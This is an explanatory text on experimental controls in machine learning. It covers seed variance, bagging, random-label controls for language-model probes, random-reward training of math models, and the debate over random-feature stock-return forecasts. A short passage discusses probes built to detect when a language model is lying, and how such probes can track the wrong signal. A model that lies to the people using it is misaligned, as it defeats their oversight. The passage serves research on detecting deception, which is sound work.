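The cheapest remedy is to publish all the scores. Ahmed, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to be Reproducible*, cite advice to use at least 25 runs, but the right number depends on the spread and on the size of the gain in question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain Δ at the 5% level, when the standard deviation between runs is σ, each method needs about

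n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ)²

runs. If σ is 5 points, a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs of each method, a gain of 3 takes 44 and a gain of 2 takes 98. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, arrives at nearly the same numbers from its own measurements. It also warns against using the wrong σ. The ups and downs of a score within a single training run are no substitute for the spread between runs.

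Two sets of runs should then be compared as whole distributions. The trading study does this by measuring how often a trained network beats a random portfolio, so a single return of +2,222% cannot distort the result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the *interquartile mean*, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest. It suits a comparison of typical runs but would be a poor choice where an occasional disaster matters.

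Even if a gain holds up on every seed, the explanation for it may be wrong. In Reveron-Fonseca's game, the network with a memory beat the one without by 25 points, and was ahead on 29 of 30 seeds and level on the other. But the memory served mostly to track time in a game with a time limit, which only a better baseline could reveal. When Reveron-Fonseca gave a memory-free network of the same size a count of the steps taken, it came within 3.3 points of the network with memory on new maps.

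### Averaging the forecasts

One can also average the forecasts of many networks and score the result, instead of averaging their scores. The rainfall study did this repeatedly with groups of different sizes. The typical spread of a forecast fell from 0.230 with one network to 0.073 with ten, 0.041 with thirty and 0.020 with a hundred, close to the usual rule that averaging n forecasts reduces the spread by a factor of √n. Averaging 30 networks also raised the correlation with actual rainfall on the 26 test years to 0.50, from 0.32 for a typical single network.

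Williams and Schuler define the aim precisely. For predictions between 0 and 1, a method is *(ε, δ)-seed-stable* if, for each test case, two runs with different seeds differ by ε or more with probability at most δ. If ε and δ are both 0.1, then for each test case, on average at most one pair of runs in ten may differ by 0.1 or more.

They prove that *bagging* can make any such method stable. In their version, one draws a random part of the training data, trains a network on it with a fresh seed, repeats this V times and averages the predictions. If v² is the variance of a single network's prediction over these draws, the average has variance v²/V. For k test cases, it is enough to take

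V ≥ ln(2k/δ)/ε² × (4v² + 2ε/3)

The variance of a number between 0 and 1 is never more than 1/4, so setting V to 1/4 is safe for any network. For one test case and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound then gives (ln 20)/0.01 × 1.067, or 320 networks. In a simulation with 100 training cases, a small network's predictions without bagging differed by more than 0.1 in 75% of pairs of seeds. With 320 bags, no pair differed by that much. Halving ε to 0.05 raises the safe number to about 1,240, but the bound is cautious and fewer networks are often enough.

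Stock forecasters also average over random choices, in one case 1,000 random draws, as a later section describes.

Bagging removes only the disagreement between seeds. If the networks have no predictive skill, their average will be stable but will have no skill either. The average also keeps any mistake that all the networks share. In the rainfall study, the six inputs were those most strongly correlated with July rainfall, apparently over all 71 years. If so, the data used to choose the inputs included the test years, and every network in the average benefits from the same leak. The correlation of 0.50 may therefore be too high, and averaging more networks would not fix that.

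### Fixing the seed

Many researchers fix one seed and publish it so that others can get the same number. This worked on a laptop's CPU, where Reveron-Fonseca reran six training runs and got the same weights down to the last bit. On a graphics processor, though, the commands that force a fixed order of arithmetic may not cover every operation, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Fixing the seed helps with finding bugs and checking that published code produces the published number. Ahmed and colleagues call this a narrow form of reproducibility, because the result still depends on the seed chosen. In *GzDRL* (2026), a network learned to make a simulated drone hover. Five runs with one seed all scored exactly 18.43, so they amount to a single measurement. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27.

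With a fixed order of arithmetic, all five runs in the trading study would have given the same result. That result could have been 83 points behind the benchmark or 307 points ahead, and anyone who reran the code would have reproduced it.

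## Random labels as a control: reading grammar from a language model

Retraining a network with new seeds shows how much its score varies, but not where the score comes from. Researchers ran into this problem when they studied what language models learn about grammar. One way to check was to retrain the same predictor on random labels and see how well it did.

### What a probe measures

A language model is a network trained to predict words in text. Each of its layers turns every word into a list of numbers, called *activations*. A *probe* is a small network that uses these activations to predict some property of the word, such as its part of speech. Researchers leave the language model unchanged and train only the probe, using text in which people have labelled every word.

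Suppose a probe labels 97% of words correctly in new sentences. The activations may encode grammar, or the probe may have learned the task from its many labelled examples. If the activations identify only the current word, the probe can learn that "the" is an article and "river" a noun, and score well without using anything the model has computed about the sentence. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020), a probe scored 93.7% on activations that represented each word without its context.

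Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe could memorise. They gave each *word type*, meaning each distinct word in the vocabulary, one random part of speech and used it wherever the word occurred. "River" might be an adverb in every sentence. Then they trained the same kind of probe on these labels and calculated

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

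Each word has to keep the same random label throughout. If every *occurrence* of "river" had its own random label, a large probe could still fit the training sentences, but no probe could beat chance on new ones. With fixed labels, a probe that memorises them can also do well on the test sentences, so the control shows how much accuracy a probe can get by memorising.

### Ten words

Suppose a language has five nouns and five verbs, and the model turns each word into a single number, the same in every sentence.

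| Word | Activation | Real label | Random label |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | noun | verb |
| child | 2 | noun | noun |
| moon | 3 | noun | noun |
| river | 4 | noun | verb |
| tree | 5 | noun | noun |
| bring | 6 | verb | verb |
| eat | 7 | verb | noun |
| go | 8 | verb | verb |
| know | 9 | verb | verb |
| sing | 10 | verb | noun |

A simple probe uses one cut-off, giving one label to everything below it and the other to everything above. With a cut-off at 5.5, it gets all ten real labels right. On the random labels, the best cut-off gets six right, so the probe's selectivity is 100 − 60 = 40 points.

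A larger probe can use seven cut-offs. It gets ten out of ten on both the real and the random labels, so its selectivity is zero. The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but only the simple probe's accuracy depends on the model having grouped the nouns together.

### Equal accuracy, unequal selectivity

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, using 39,832 training sentences and 45 parts of speech. The weight counts below follow from the probes' layouts.

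| Probe | Weights | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 46,080 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 1,069,000 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 10,690 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 numbers | 10,690 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |

The first two probes differ by 0.1 points in accuracy and 21.5 points in selectivity. The larger one could have got most of its score by memorising words, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo, even though it is slightly higher. The gap in selectivity does not prove that the larger probe memorised words, and selectivity is not the share of the accuracy that comes from grammar.

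The number of weights alone doesn't determine how much a probe can memorise. The last two probes have the same number of weights, but the one with a hidden layer, which lets it respond nonlinearly to the inputs, memorised far more random labels. Dropout, the usual way of restraining probes at the time, did not reliably reduce memorisation.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). By accuracy alone, the first layer seems to represent parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suggest, however, that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which would help a probe that relies on memory.

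### Should a probe be small?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, whatever its size. Their aim was to measure the information that activations R carry about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average loss on new words can't be lower than H(T | R), apart from sampling error, so H(T) minus that loss is a lower bound on the information the activations carry about the label. A better probe gives a closer bound. On this view, limiting the probe only makes us underestimate the information.

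They also asked why a probe should lose credit for memorising, since learning a language involves a lot of memorising. And fixed random labels remove ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it always has the same label in the control.

Pimentel and colleagues prove that if every sentence produces different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. This is awkward for their argument, because a perfect probe would then reveal something about English but nothing about the model. They accept that the useful question may be how *easily* a probe can extract the information, but they leave it to others to define ease of extraction. For that question, a limit or penalty on the probe's complexity is reasonable.

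They proposed a different control, which compares the model's activations with a list of numbers for each word that stays the same in every context. The activations of BERT, a later language model, gave more information about parts of speech than these fixed lists in only five of eleven languages. In English the gain was 0.16 bits out of 3.61. Some estimated gains were negative. The true gain cannot be negative, so even their best probes were limited by the training data.

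Voita and Titov charge the probe for its effort. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first batch uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on that batch, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total, or *description length*, is

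L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label)

where t₁ is the size of the first batch, K is the number of possible labels, and p is the probability the probe gave to each later label before seeing it. A label with a probability of 0.5 costs one bit, and one with 0.99 costs about 0.014 bits. A probe that finds a simple rule early saves bits on every later batch, while one that has to memorise each word keeps paying for new ones.

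| Activations | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Kilobits, real labels | Kilobits, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word without context | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

In the first row, the probe is more accurate on the random labels, because a word's real label sometimes depends on context and its random label never does. Description length still distinguishes the real labels from the random ones, and it was also steadier across seeds. The first layer had higher accuracy than the second with one seed and lower accuracy with another, while the description lengths stayed well apart over five seeds. This answers much of the dispute about probe size, but a description length still has to be compared with something, and Voita and Titov used random labels for that too.

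### Random labels and random networks

Researchers use a second control that keeps the real labels but gives the language model random weights. If a probe does as well on this model as on the trained one, its score does not show that training taught the model anything about the property. Random labels instead test whether the probe could have learned almost any labelling of the same words, so a probe can pass either control and fail the other.

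Even random layers mix information from neighbouring words, which can help a probe. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's word inputs but ran them through an untrained network. A linear probe on the result scored 96.3%, almost the same accuracy as the 96.6% for ELMo's trained second layer. But the untrained network's selectivity was only 20.6, compared with 31.4 for the trained layer, so its probe had more opportunity to rely on word identity. Voita and Titov found a similar pattern on a different set of texts. Their probes scored 95.7% with random layers and 97.8% with the trained first layer, but encoding the labels took 294 kilobits with the random layers and 192 with the trained one.

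The random-label and random-model controls also interact. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the probe used activations from a random model instead of a trained one, although Hewitt and Liang had written that only the probe could learn random labels. Accuracy on random labels therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so selectivity doesn't measure either one alone.

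Random networks have since become a control for *sparse autoencoders*, which rewrite a language model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. People or other models then try to describe these features, for example as "names of cities". *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that scoring features automatically for how understandable they are does not separate trained language models from random ones. A good score is therefore poor evidence that the features reflect something the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also tests these autoencoders against random baselines.

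### Probes for deception

Researchers now train probes to detect when a model is lying, but they have not settled on how large the probes should be. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses both linear probes and two-layer probes with 256 hidden units. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares a range of probes, partly to see whether restricting a probe keeps it from fitting the phrasing of the examples.

Even a linear probe can overfit when it has few examples. If a layer has 4,096 activations, the probe can usually fit any assignment of "true" and "false" to 300 statements, so it needs to be tested on new statements, preferably with different wording.

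If each statement appears only once and has its own random label, every probe will score near chance on new statements, however much it can memorise. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, assigned random answers to individual questions and used cross-validation. Its probes had a selectivity above 25 points at one position in the model and below 10 at another. This kind of control can catch leakage or a faulty test, but it can't measure useful memorising as Hewitt and Liang's control did. A researcher could measure that by attaching the random labels to something that recurs, such as the topic or sentence template.

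Neither control catches a probe that has found a real signal but the wrong one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes trained only on cases where the model was supposed to answer truthfully. In every such case the true answer is also the answer the task prescribes, so the data fit a "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" equally well. For one prompt, two probes that were both perfect on new truthful examples scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same set of trials in which the true and prescribed answers differed. Shuffling the labels would remove both signals, so either kind of probe would pass. Only examples in which the two answers differ can distinguish the probes.

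### Rewarding a model at random

The same idea can test whether a training method teaches a model anything. In a common method for improving mathematical reasoning, a language model writes several answers to each question, and a program gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. Training then makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) assigned the rewards by coin toss instead in *Spurious Rewards*.

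Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Training with correct rewards raised its accuracy by 29.1 points, random rewards raised it by 21.4, and rewards for *wrong* answers raised it by 24.1. But the spurious rewards usually failed to help models from two other families, Llama and OLMo, and sometimes made them worse.

Since a coin toss carries no information about mathematics, the Qwen model must already have had most of what it needed for the higher score. One candidate is its habit of writing Python code in its answers, without running it. Before training, the model did this in 65% of its answers, and it got 60.9% of those right, against 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Making the model begin its answers with a sentence about using Python raised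 its accuracy by 15 points without any training.

Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same team, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised the Qwen model's score by 19.4 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on this kind of training, including Shao and colleagues', and found that most reported starting scores well below those from standard evaluations. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when properly tested.

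Another explanation is that the model had memorised the test questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave the Qwen model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none. When they trained and tested Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards gave a steady improvement.

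Memorisation can't fully explain these gains, though. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains from random rewards on newly generated problems with an OLMo model partway through its training. In one experiment with 16 runs, the average gain was 4.5 points, but nearly all of it came from one run that rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. The other fifteen gained about 0.4 points on average. When the model trained on answers it had written itself, the average gain was 13.7 points and depended much less on one run.

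Researchers still disagree about how a random reward can improve a model. Shao and colleagues attribute it to *clipping*, a limit on how much each update can change the model, which they think favours behaviour that was already common. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that clipping was too weak to matter and often got better results without it. They think stronger models benefit more because fewer of their randomly rewarded answers are wrong. But when Mao and colleagues trained two versions of a model on identical answers and rewards, the stronger version still gained more, so the quality of the answers can't fully explain the difference.

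A new training method that adds 20 points to this Qwen model's score has done no better than random rewards, whatever explains their effect. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using random or other spurious rewards as a routine control and testing on several families of models.

### What makes a control fair

A good control keeps the inputs, model size, tuning effort and amount of data the same, and removes only the signal in question. Tuning is easy to overlook. If a researcher tries fifty settings on the real labels and one on the random labels, only the real task benefits from picking the best score. The amount of data matters because memorising usually needs more examples than learning a rule, so a control with fewer examples would exaggerate the gap between the real task and the random one.

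Removing *only* the claimed signal is harder. Suppose the shop's owner from the first section shuffles the monthly sales targets. This destroys both any subtle pattern in past sales and the upward trend, so a network that has learned only that sales are rising would easily beat the control. The randomly scattered maps in the aftershock study had the same weakness. Finance researchers who resample their predictors, and AI researchers who randomise the outcomes when training a forecaster, also have to decide what the control should preserve.

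As a control, *Refit the Probe* (2026) gave each sequence of symbols the complete series of labels from another sequence, which preserved how the labels change from one position to the next. The control probes had the same capacity and training budget as the real ones. On a task with two possible labels, the control probes scored within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%.

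That study used ten shuffles and three seeds, which is plenty for a gap of 50 points, but a small gap needs more. With no signal, the real score would still have a 1 in 11 chance, or 9%, of beating all ten shuffled scores. Reaching the usual 5% threshold takes at least nineteen shuffles.

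## Stock returns forecast from twelve months of data

A network with 12,000 adjustable weights and twelve training cases can fit almost any noise. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, published in the *Journal of Finance*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) trained such networks on twelve months of American share returns at a time, and the forecasts still appeared to time the market well. They also proved that, under certain conditions, return forecasts keep improving as the model gets larger. By August 2025, at least six other papers had challenged the paper, according to Brown's Bloomberg column *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans* (2025).

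Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, reran the method and matched the headline scores exactly. The dispute is over what produced them. The network may have learned something from its predictors, or it may have reproduced a simple rule, based on recent returns, that happened to make money for much of the twentieth century.

### Twelve thousand features from fifteen predictors

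The network forecasts next month's return on a broad index of American shares, using data from 1926 to 2020. Its fifteen inputs are last month's market return and fourteen standard economic predictors, such as dividend yield, inflation and interest rates. Goyal and Welch, who compiled the fourteen predictors, concluded in 2008 that forecasts based on them would not have helped an investor time the market.

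*Random Fourier features* turn these fifteen inputs into as many new ones as a researcher wants. The program draws fifteen random numbers, uses them as weights to add up the inputs, doubles the sum, and takes its sine and cosine. Doing this 6,000 times gives 12,000 features. The result is a neural network with two layers, in which the first layer keeps its random starting weights and training fits only the second:

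forecast = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + … + β_P S_P

Here S₁ to S_P are the features and β₁ to β_P are the fitted weights. The formula has no *intercept*, a constant added to every forecast, and this omission became one of the main points of dispute.

With 12,000 weights and twelve returns, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. *Ridge regression* settles on one set by minimising

average squared error + λ(β₁² + β₂² + … + β_P²)

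A larger penalty λ gives smaller weights and forecasts closer to zero. When the penalty is close to zero, the method gives the smallest weights that still fit the training data perfectly.

Each month, the program refitted the weights to the previous twelve months of data, so every forecast was tested on data not used in the fitting. An imaginary investor then held shares in proportion to the forecast. Kelly and colleagues also tried training windows of 60 and 120 months.

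### Why a larger model might do better

A huge model doesn't necessarily produce wild forecasts. Suppose the training window is a single month with a return of 3%. Every feature equals 1 in that month, and in the next month each is randomly +1 or −1. With one feature, the fitted weight is 3% and the next forecast is either +3% or −3%, which is pure noise. With a hundred features, the smallest weights that fit are 0.03% each. The random signs mostly cancel, so the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.3%.

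Extra features therefore make the noise less harmful once there are many more features than training cases. In this example they reduce the harm by shrinking the forecast towards zero, which doesn't make the forecast informative. Kelly and colleagues also argue that the true relation between predictors and returns is unknown and probably not a straight line, and that a model with more features can approximate it better.

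Their theorem combines the two effects. It assumes that returns depend on a large set of features and that the forecaster uses only some of them, with the best possible penalty. The included features must also be statistically similar to the omitted ones and almost uncorrelated with them. Under these conditions, the expected Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, always rises with the share of features included. The theorem doesn't establish how much a forecaster can gain from twelve months of data.

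### The reported performance

The working paper of the same title, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), compares the network with linear models that use the fifteen predictors directly. The table shows the results for the twelve-month window. The *information ratio* is the Sharpe ratio of the part of a strategy's return that a fixed holding in the market does not explain.

| Model | Penalty | Sharpe ratio | Information ratio | Worst month, in standard deviations |
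|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 15 predictors | almost none | −0.11 | −0.16 | −98.5 |
| Linear, 15 predictors | 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.33 | −2.4 |
| 12,000 random features | 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.31 | −1.2 |

The network's information ratio has a t-statistic of 2.9. (A t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 or below about -2 are significant at the 5% level.) The investor also cut back on shares before 14 of the 15 recessions in the test period, and Kelly and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to do so.

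In the working paper's results, 0.47 is the timing strategy's own Sharpe ratio, although the introduction presents it as an improvement over buying and holding the market. Buying and holding had a ratio of 0.51 over almost the same years, according to later calculations by Guo, Huang and colleagues, so the timing strategy alone was slightly worse. It could still help an investor who held both. An information ratio of 0.31 would raise the best combination's Sharpe ratio to √(0.51² + 0.31²), or about 0.60, if the investor knew the right proportions in advance.

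The middle row also fits poorly with a paper about the benefits of large models, because a linear model with fifteen weights and the same penalty did about as well. Kelly and colleagues answer that the network had smaller losses and earned returns that the linear strategy didn't explain, with an information ratio of 0.26 against it (t = 2.5). With longer training windows, the network also did better against the market, with information ratios of about 0.25, compared with 0.10 and 0.13 for the linear model.

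### A weighted average of past returns

Nagel's explanation begins with the algebra of a perfect fit. Let r be the list of twelve training returns, S the table of features for the twelve training months, and s the list of today's features. The smallest weights that fit perfectly are β = Sᵀ(SSᵀ)⁻¹r, so the forecast is

sᵀβ = sᵀSᵀ(SSᵀ)⁻¹ r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₂r₁₂

The forecast is a weighted sum of the last twelve returns. This holds for any regression of this kind with more features than training cases. The weights w depend only on the features, not on the returns.

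With thousands of random features, the formula simplifies further. The product of two months' feature lists comes close to a *Gaussian kernel*, which measures how similar the original fifteen predictors were in those months:

k = exp(−2d²)

where d is the distance between the two sets of predictors. Identical months have a similarity of 1, and very different months have a similarity near 0.

Suppose there are only two training months. The more recent one has a similarity of 0.5 to today, the older one has 0.3, and their similarity to each other is 0.5. The weights must satisfy

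w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 0.5

0.5w₁ + w₂ = 0.3

The solution is w₁ = 0.35/0.75, or about 0.47, and w₂ = 0.05/0.75, or about 0.07. The older month gets very little weight because the more recent month already accounts for most of its resemblance to today.

If the market rose 3% after the more recent month's predictors and fell 1% after the older month's, the forecast is 0.467 × 3 − 0.067 × 1, or about +1.3%. If it fell 3% and rose 1% instead, the forecast is −1.3%. In both cases the method predicts that the latest move will continue, without testing whether moves usually do.

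Most of the fifteen predictors change slowly, so today's dividend yield, for example, is probably closer to last month's than to any other value from the past year. The newest return therefore tends to get the largest weight, and the forecast becomes a form of *momentum*, the strategy of buying what has recently gone up.

The size of the bet depends on how much the predictors have been moving. If all the distances in the example double, d² quadruples and each similarity is raised to the fourth power. The similarities to today fall from 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.063 and 0.008, and the weights fall to about 0.062 and 0.004. The forecast shrinks to roughly a seventh of its former size, although the returns are the same. The investor therefore holds fewer shares whenever the predictors are volatile. Nagel argues that this explains the retreat before recessions, when the predictors are usually more volatile.

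He then wrote down a rule that does the same thing openly:

position = 0.05 × (1/σ²) × (12r₁ + 11r₂ + … + 1r₁₂)/78

Here r₁ is the most recent monthly return and σ² is the average variance of the fifteen predictors over the past year. This *volatility-timed momentum* rule has no fitted weights. Its information ratio was 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the 12,000-feature network in Nagel's version of the test. When he controlled for the rule as well as the market, the network's information ratio fell to 0.10, with a t-statistic of 0.95.

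Kelly and colleagues had considered a similar objection before publication. They thank the journal's editor, Nagel, for pointing out that slow-moving predictors would make the forecasts behave like momentum. They answered that an ordinary momentum strategy did not explain the performance, and that the three most useful predictors were the fastest-moving ones. But their momentum strategy scaled its bets by the volatility of past returns, while Nagel's scales them by the volatility of the predictors, so their test doesn't rule out his strategy as an explanation.

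### Two kinds of standardisation

The published method departs from this derivation by dividing every feature by its standard deviation in each training window, a step that looks like routine data preparation. Fallahgoul (2025), in *High-Dimensional Learning in Finance*, proves that this makes the kernel depend on the training window, and that adding features does not remove the difference. In a typical set-up with 12,000 features and twelve months, the similarities were off by more than 40% on average.

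Standardisation weakens the link to the Gaussian formula, but the forecast is still a weighted average of past returns. Nagel found no exact formula for the standardised version, though a slightly shifted form of the Gaussian formula reproduced the weight on the latest return with a correlation of 0.99 and the forecasts with a correlation of 0.93.

Kelly and colleagues also standardised each market return by dividing it by the market's volatility over the previous twelve months. This can create predictability that the raw returns lack. Suppose the expected return is always 0.7% a month, but volatility varies between 4% and 7%. The expected standardised return then varies between 0.175 and 0.10, and anyone who knows the recent volatility can partly predict it. In Nagel's simulations this effect gave the network an information ratio of only about 0.05, so it explains little of the result. He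 avoided the effect in his own tests by using unstandardised returns, which lowered the network's information ratio from 0.30 to 0.26.

### Returns that reverse and predictors with random signs

If the method learns from returns, it should behave differently when returns follow a different pattern. Nagel tested this by adding an artificial series to the real market returns, so that rises tended to be followed by falls. The fifteen predictors included last month's return, so the method had the information needed to detect the reversals.

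The network's forecasts continued to follow momentum, and trading on them lost money. Their information ratio was −0.19, compared with −0.43 for the simple rule. The network's loss falls just short of significance (t = −1.84), so on its own it is moderate evidence. Twelve noisy months may be too few to detect reversals, but a method that failed to detect them should end up near zero rather than systematically wrong.

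Nagel's other control kept the real returns and altered the predictors. It serves the same purpose as random labels in language-model research. Shuffling the predictors completely would also have destroyed their slow movement, which Nagel believed was responsible for the score, so he split each predictor's monthly value into a part that followed from the previous month and a new shock. He then flipped the sign of each shock at random and rebuilt the series. An unexpected rise in inflation, for example, might become an equally large fall. The new series moved as slowly as the originals and had calm and turbulent periods at the same times, but they had lost most of their information about whether returns would be high or low.

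The network's information ratio barely changed, falling from 0.255 to 0.228. It was still significant, with a t-statistic of 2.16.

Kelly and Malamud had run a similar test and got the opposite result. Nagel says their artificial predictors also moved slowly, but the shocks had constant volatility, and the method failed. The main difference between the two tests is whether the artificial predictors keep the timing of calm and turbulent periods. Together, the tests suggest that the method's performance depends on when the predictors are volatile and hardly at all on whether they go up or down.

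Nagel acknowledges that his control preserves any real link between volatile predictors and future returns, and a flexible model could in principle learn such a link. The algebra makes this unlikely here, because the method makes smaller bets in turbulent times whether or not doing so was profitable in the training data.

### How much a forecaster can learn in a year

Nagel also calculated how well the method could do if the theory behind it were exactly right. He assumed that returns depend on P independent features, that the signal is spread evenly across them, and that the forecaster knows which features to use. When P is much larger than the number of training months T, his formula for the monthly Sharpe ratio is close to

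√(T/P) / (1 + σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise relative to that of the signal. With twelve months, 12,000 features and σ² = 5, the value used in the original paper's theoretical examples, the result is 0.005 a month, or less than 0.02 a year. The reported information ratio was about 0.30. Even with no noise at all, the formula gives only about 0.11 a year.

Twelve observations can reveal at most twelve directions in a 12,000-dimensional space, so a model can't learn the rest of the signal from them. Fallahgoul reached a similar conclusion using a different argument. He calculates that with 12,000 features and a signal that explains 2% to 3% of the variation in returns, reliable learning would take more than 25 to 30 years of data.

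The real signal might be spread less evenly, mostly in the few directions in which the predictors vary most, and a year of data could then reveal more of it. But the method also did worse with longer training windows. Nagel's information ratios were 0.26 with twelve months and 0.16 with both sixty and 120. More data should normally help a method that learns stable relations. Relations that change every few years could explain the decline, but so could a rule that works only because it follows recent returns.

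### The missing intercept

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, propose an even simpler baseline, the average return over the past twelve months. It is what ridge regression with an intercept would predict if the features were useless. With an intercept, the forecast becomes

past average return + (today's features − their past average) × β

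As the penalty grows, the weights β shrink towards zero and only the past average remains. Guo and colleagues prove that the past average is the best forecast when the features have no predictive power. Using a very large number of features has nearly the same effect, even without a penalty. In a standard approximation, the useless features add an error of σ²/(P/T − 1), where σ² is now the variance of returns around their average. With 1,000 features for each training month, this is about 0.1% of the unavoidable error.

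The original network had no intercept, although the returns it was trained on averaged well above zero. In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, a reply to their critics, Kelly and Malamud (2025) defended the omission by saying that the average monthly return was close to zero, at 0.007. Guo and colleagues object that the network was trained on standardised returns, which averaged 0.16, with a t-statistic of 5.

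A network can partly make up for a missing intercept. A feature that stays between 0.79 and 0.81 all year is nearly constant, so a weight on it works like an intercept. *Centring*, which subtracts each feature's average over the training window, prevents this. The table shows results for a penalty of 1,000 and a twelve-month window. The first three columns of figures are Sharpe ratios. The last two are t-statistics for the return left over after allowing first for the market alone, then for the market and a strategy based on the twelve-month average.

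| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 | 1931–2020 | t, beyond market | t, beyond market and average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 | – | – |
| Twelve-month average | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 2.70 | – |
| Linear model, original set-up | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 2.75 | 0.56 |
| 12,000 features, original set-up | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 3.02 | 1.81 |
| 12,000 features, centred, with intercept | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 2.91 | 1.16 |
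| 12,000 features, centred, no intercept | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 1.15 | 1.14 |

With an intercept, the network's returns had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the twelve-month average, and the network did not perform significantly better. Without an intercept or anything to replace it, most of the network's performance disappeared. *Is Complexity Virtuous* (Elmore and Strauss, 2025) reports a similar result for forecasts with a large penalty, which had a correlation of 0.975 with the average return over the past year.

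The success also came mostly in the earlier period. The twelve-month average and the network both beat buying and holding before 1975. After that, neither did, and neither earned a significant return beyond the market. Kelly and colleagues had reported that information ratios in the second half of their sample were about half those in the first, and Nagel found that almost all the gains came before the 1970s.

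This account fits the original set-up less well. The set-up's returns had a correlation of only 0.50 with those of the twelve-month average, and its t-statistic beyond that baseline was 1.81, a p-value of about 0.07. The past average explains a good part of the original performance but may not explain all of it.

Guo and colleagues also ran a control that replaced each training window's features with a block of the same length from another time. This kept the features' movements intact but broke their connection with the returns. Over 100 repeats, the Sharpe ratio averaged 0.43, the same as with the real features. Forecasts from the real features had larger errors than those from all 100 scrambled versions, though the differences were tiny. But this test used the version with an intercept, which stays close to the past average whatever the features are, so it is weaker evidence about the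 original version. The test also chose the penalty from a single validation month each time, which makes the choice very noisy.

### A thousand random draws

The random numbers in the first layer play the same role as a seed. Kelly and colleagues drew them 1,000 times, calculated a Sharpe ratio for each draw and reported the average. According to Nagel, Jonathan Berk objected in 2023 that no investor could have earned this average. An investor would have to pick one draw or combine the 1,000 forecasts into a single portfolio, which would have its own Sharpe ratio.

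The distinction matters most for small models. Suppose that every draw gives a strategy with the same average return and volatility, and that any two of these strategies have a correlation of ρ. Combining n of them leaves the average return unchanged and reduces the volatility, so

combined Sharpe ratio = single Sharpe ratio / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Combining 1,000 draws doubles the Sharpe ratio if ρ is 0.25, but raises it by only half a percent if ρ is 0.99. A model with two random features depends heavily on which two are drawn, so its draws will differ and combining them can help a lot. Nagel found that with 12,000 features, the weights on past returns hardly differed between draws.

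Berk's objection has little effect on the headline figure. Guo and colleagues combined the returns of 100 draws before calculating the Sharpe ratio and got 0.46, against the original 0.47. The order of averaging does, however, affect the claim that larger models do better, because averaging the Sharpe ratios afterwards leaves out the benefit small models get from being combined. When Daniel Buncic combined the forecasts first in a 2025 paper, performance no longer rose with the number of features. According to Fallahgoul, Buncic also found that once the model had an intercept, linear models with only the fifteen predictors did substantially better than the complex ones.

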